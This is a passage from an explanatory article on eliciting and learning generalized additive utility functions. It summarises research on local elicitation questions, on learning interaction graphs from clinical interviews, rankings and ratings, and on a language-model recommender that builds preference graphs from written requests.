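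The order matters because each answer should leave only one unknown. Gonzales and Perny start at an outer node of the tree, complete its table, remove it, and continue with another outer node. Vassend's order, from effects back to causes, needs a causal graph. Each menu in the list differs from the reference menu in at most two attributes, which keeps the questions fairly simple. We can now work out the values of menus we never asked about. For example, a menu of cake, steak, red wine and blue cheese is worth −1 + 7 + 2 = 8.

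The savings depend on the size of the groups and the number of values. These counts exclude the two numbers that set the zero and unit:

| Attributes | Questions for a full table | Questions for the GAI function |
|---|---|---|
| Three in a chain, two values each | 6 | 4 |
| Four in a chain, two values each | 14 | 6 |
| Four in a chain, five values each | 623 | 63 |
| Four in a ring, two values each | 14 | 7 |

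The ring is awkward because its network isn't a tree. If we enlarge the groups to make it one, the questionnaire grows from seven questions to ten, and Gonzales and Perny point out that we could calculate some of the answers from earlier ones. If we keep the original groups, an answer may involve several unknowns. The analyst then has to collect equations and solve them all at the end, and it is harder to see which question to ask next.

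### Questions about part of an outcome

A question about a complete outcome mentions every attribute, even if most of them stay at their reference values. Braziunas and Boutilier think such questions are too demanding when there are more than a handful of attributes. They show that a question about one group only has to mention that group and its neighbours, which are the other attributes that share a group with one of its members.

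Take the person who is planning ten dinners and dislikes having the same thing two evenings running. To fill in the table for the fifth and sixth evenings, we tell them to assume fish on the fourth and seventh, and ask only about gambles on the fifth and sixth. The other six dinners don't affect the answers, because no term contains both one of them and the fifth or sixth dinner, so they add the same amount of utility to every option in the question.

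These local questions put each group on its own scale, with 1 for its best combination and 0 for its worst. Getting all the groups onto one scale does require complete outcomes, but only two for each group, or one if the reference outcome is also the worst outcome. For the original diner with three attributes, the local scales are:

| Group | Assumption | Local utilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Wine and main course** | ice cream | steak with red 1, fish with white 4/7, steak with white 3/7, fish with red 0 |
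| **Main course and dessert** | red wine | steak with ice cream 1, steak with cake 6/7, fish with cake 1/7, fish with ice cream 0 |

Both scales run from the reference menu to steak with red wine and ice cream, so one global question gives the length of both, which is 7. The entry for steak with cake is then 7 × (6/7 − 1) = −1, as before. We subtract 1 because the first table already includes the value of steak with ice cream.

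Braziunas and Boutilier tested their approach on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and 61,917,364,224 possible cars. The utility function has 13 groups of at most five attributes each, and 378 numbers. Their program starts with a probability distribution over each number and asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether one combination is better than a particular gamble, rather than asking for exact utilities. It takes about a second to choose each question, picking the one that should most improve its recommendation.

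With simulated customers, 50 of these questions cut the error in the recommendation by at least half, while 100 questions about randomly chosen combinations cut it by at most 20%. But the simulated customers never made mistakes, and the program started with the graph and the answers to the global questions. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) presents another way to choose questions, based on limiting how much worse the recommended option could be than the best one.

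### Learning the graph from many people

All these procedures start from a known graph. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) tried to find a graph from the utilities of many people. They treated a person's utility function as having a probability distribution, which we can estimate from a sample of the population.

The data came from women at a prenatal diagnosis clinic in San Francisco who were deciding whether to have a test for Down's syndrome. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage. An outcome consisted of the type of test, whether the fetus had Down's syndrome, whether and how the pregnancy ended early, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she had a later successful pregnancy. These factors give 108 possible outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers could cover only about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would have taken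 more than six hours.

Chajewska and Koller used interviews with the 51 women who had answered questions about 22 outcomes, and treated the other outcomes as missing data. Their model divides the population into types, each with its own GAI groups. Within a type, the numbers in the tables vary from person to person according to a normal distribution. The model treats a person's answers as their utilities plus random noise. The program searches for a good set of groups by adding or removing one attribute at a time, re-estimating the numbers, and scoring how well the result explains the data.

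The best models divided the women into three types, and models scored higher when the types had different graphs than when they shared one. Chajewska and Koller found some of the links intuitive, such as those joining the loss of a pregnancy to Down's syndrome and to future pregnancy. But they warned that the sample was too small to show the true structure.

Their simulations support this warning. With three attributes and only one type of person, the program needed between 100 and 750 people to recover a chain of two overlapping groups. With two types, it always gave the same answer for samples of 10 to 100 people, one type with no links and one with every link, whatever the true graphs were. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 people to get the graphs right or nearly right. The real data had five attributes, three types and 51 women, so the graphs may be a poor guide to what these women wanted.

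If we had a reliable model, it would shorten the interview for the next person. For four attributes with three values each, grouped as A, BC and CD, 17 answers would determine all 81 utilities. The model could also flag a very unusual set of answers, which might mean that the person is unusual or was tired.

### Learning the graph from rankings and ratings

Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012), in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, learn a utility function only from how a person ranks outcomes. They prove that this can be done in polynomial time if the size of the groups has a fixed limit. The function only has to match the ranking, so the program has more functions to choose from, which allows a more compact graph. But some of the links it leaves out may matter for gambles, as the link between health and wealth does in the original table.

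*Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) places no limit on the size of the groups. Its program learns from overall ratings, such as a score for each job candidate. The program considers a term for every possible group of attributes, and a penalty on the terms' weights pushes most of the weights to zero. Each term must average zero over each of its attributes, so that amounts can't be moved from one term to another. *Learning Preference Models* (Herin, 2025) also offers a version with reference values and shows how the method could use choices between pairs of options, although the experiments still use ratings.

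In one set of simulations, Herin and colleagues created random utility functions of ten attributes, which allow 1,023 possible groups. The program saw 140 ratings with random errors (a standard deviation of 0.05), and then predicted the utilities of other outcomes:

| Largest true group | Largest group found, on average | Average error in utility | False groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.026 | 0% |
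| 2 | 2.0 | 0.036 | 1% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.067 | 8% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.085 | 20% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.082 | 16% |

A false group is one that isn't part of any true group. The program does well when attributes interact only in pairs, but with groups of four, about one in five of the groups it finds is false. The last column doesn't count groups that the program missed.

They also tried six real datasets. On 1,000 ratings of lecturers, the program's average error was 47% lower than that of an additive model, and on 1,000 judgments of job applicants it was 76% lower. On another set of job candidates, the additive model did slightly better, so the extra groups didn't reduce the error. One of the datasets covers the performance of computer processors and another the fuel consumption of cars, neither of which is a preference.

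A link learned from ratings shows how attributes combine in the ratings, which may differ from how they combine in gambles. Chajewska and Koller had two sets of answers from each woman, one from gambles and one from marking a point on a scale. They kept the sets separate because the two methods are known to give very different utilities.

### Graphs from a written request

The recommendation system in *Modeling Preference Dependencies with Directed Acyclic Graphs for Narrative-Driven Recommendation* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a person's written request for films, books or anime into a graph of wishes. An arrow from one wish to another means that the second refines the first. If someone asks for a romance that develops through conflict, an arrow runs from romance to conflict, but there is no arrow if they ask for romance and conflict as separate ingredients.

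The language model first splits the request into wishes. Someone who mentions *Harry Potter* might get separate nodes for its genre, its director and each of its main actors. For every pair of wishes, the model then decides whether one refines the other and, if so, draws an arrow between them. These separate judgments can produce a cycle, for example from romance to conflict to reconciliation and back to romance. The model removes the arrow that the request supports least, in this case the one from reconciliation to romance, and repeats this until no cycles remain. It also removes an arrow if a longer path already connects the same two wishes.

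In a CP-net, deleting an arrow from a cycle could misrepresent the person's preferences. Liu and colleagues remove cycles because they need an order in which to refine the wishes. The language model describes each wish in the light of the earlier ones, and the program searches the web for items that fit. The model then scores each passage it finds from 0 (it contradicts the wish) to 4 (it says nearly the same thing). The score at a node is

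score for this wish + 0.7 × the highest score among its parents.

If a passage about a film scores 4 for romance and 3 for conflict, the conflict node contributes 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. The program adds the contributions from all the nodes where it found the film and ranks the films by the total.

The numbers measure how well some text supports a wish. They don't form a utility function in the classical sense, because nobody has compared any gambles to obtain them. A passage saying that the couple never argue would score 0 for conflict, but the node would still contribute 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, more than a film gets if the search finds no passage for that node. A missing arrow also doesn't mean that two wishes are independent, since someone could list romance and humour separately and still enjoy each more when the film has both.

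Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 requests for films, 30 for books and 30 for anime, all based on posts in online communities. The table gives the share of each system's top ten recommendations that people in those communities had also suggested:

| System | Films | Books | Anime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference graph, with a release-year filter | 0.365 | 0.423 | 0.247 |
| Preference graph, without the filter | 0.301 | 0.423 | 0.247 |
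| GPT-6-Astra | 0.321 | 0.180 | 0.147 |
| OCG-Agent, with the filter | 0.288 | 0.220 | 0.117 |

The system is clearly ahead on books and anime. On films, it beats GPT-6-Astra only with the filter, which removes films from the wrong period and is unrelated to the arrows.

It is hard to tell how much the arrows help. Liu and colleagues treat the comparison with OCG-Agent, an earlier system without a preference graph, as a test of removing the arrows. But OCG-Agent also describes the wishes differently and considers only about 20 items per request, while the new system considers between 250 and 690. In another test, adding up the scores from different nodes worked better than averaging them or taking the highest, but all three versions kept the arrows. A more direct test would remove only the arrows and keep the same wishes and candidate items.

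### How would we notice a wrong graph?

The only harm from an unnecessary link is extra questions, because a larger table can represent everything that the smaller ones could. A missing link leads to wrong utilities, and we may not notice. Each of the six answers about the diner's menus fills in one new entry, so any six answers would fit the graph. Braziunas and Boutilier likewise say that their method involves no question whose answer could be inconsistent.

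To find a mistake, we have to ask more questions than we need to fill in the tables. The tables predict a utility of 8 for cake, steak, red wine and blue cheese. If the diner's answer implies 5, either an earlier answer was wrong or the diner cares about a combination that isn't in any group, such as cake with blue cheese. Chajewska and Koller recommend asking each new person a few redundant questions. When a program learns from ratings, its errors on new cases reveal these problems, as they did for the additive model of the lecturers.

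We can also check whether two attributes need a link by repeating a question about one with the other changed. In an example from Gonzales and Perny, the middle value of one attribute is as good as a gamble between its best and worst values when the chance of the best is 0.519, 0.467 or 0.505, depending on a second attribute. An additive function would require the same chance each time, so the two attributes need a link. Choices between guaranteed outcomes that differ only in the first attribute wouldn't reveal this, because the ranking of its three values never changes. A real person's answers might not reveal it either, because random errors can easily hide a difference of 0.05. Practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people get tired.

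The alternative is to ask people directly which attributes interact, but there is little evidence that they can judge this reliably. Keeney's interview with the vice-president shows that someone can answer such questions about ten attributes, but not that the answers were right. Chajewska and Koller think people find it much harder to break down utilities than probabilities, because the utility of one attribute has no intuitive meaning until we assume something about the others. They also report that earlier researchers looked for additive structure in databases of people's utilities and rarely found it, so people who say that attributes don't interact may often be wrong. Chajewska and Koller inferred their links from the women's utilities without asking the women which attributes interacted. Braziunas and Boutilier left user studies and the problem of finding the graph for later work.
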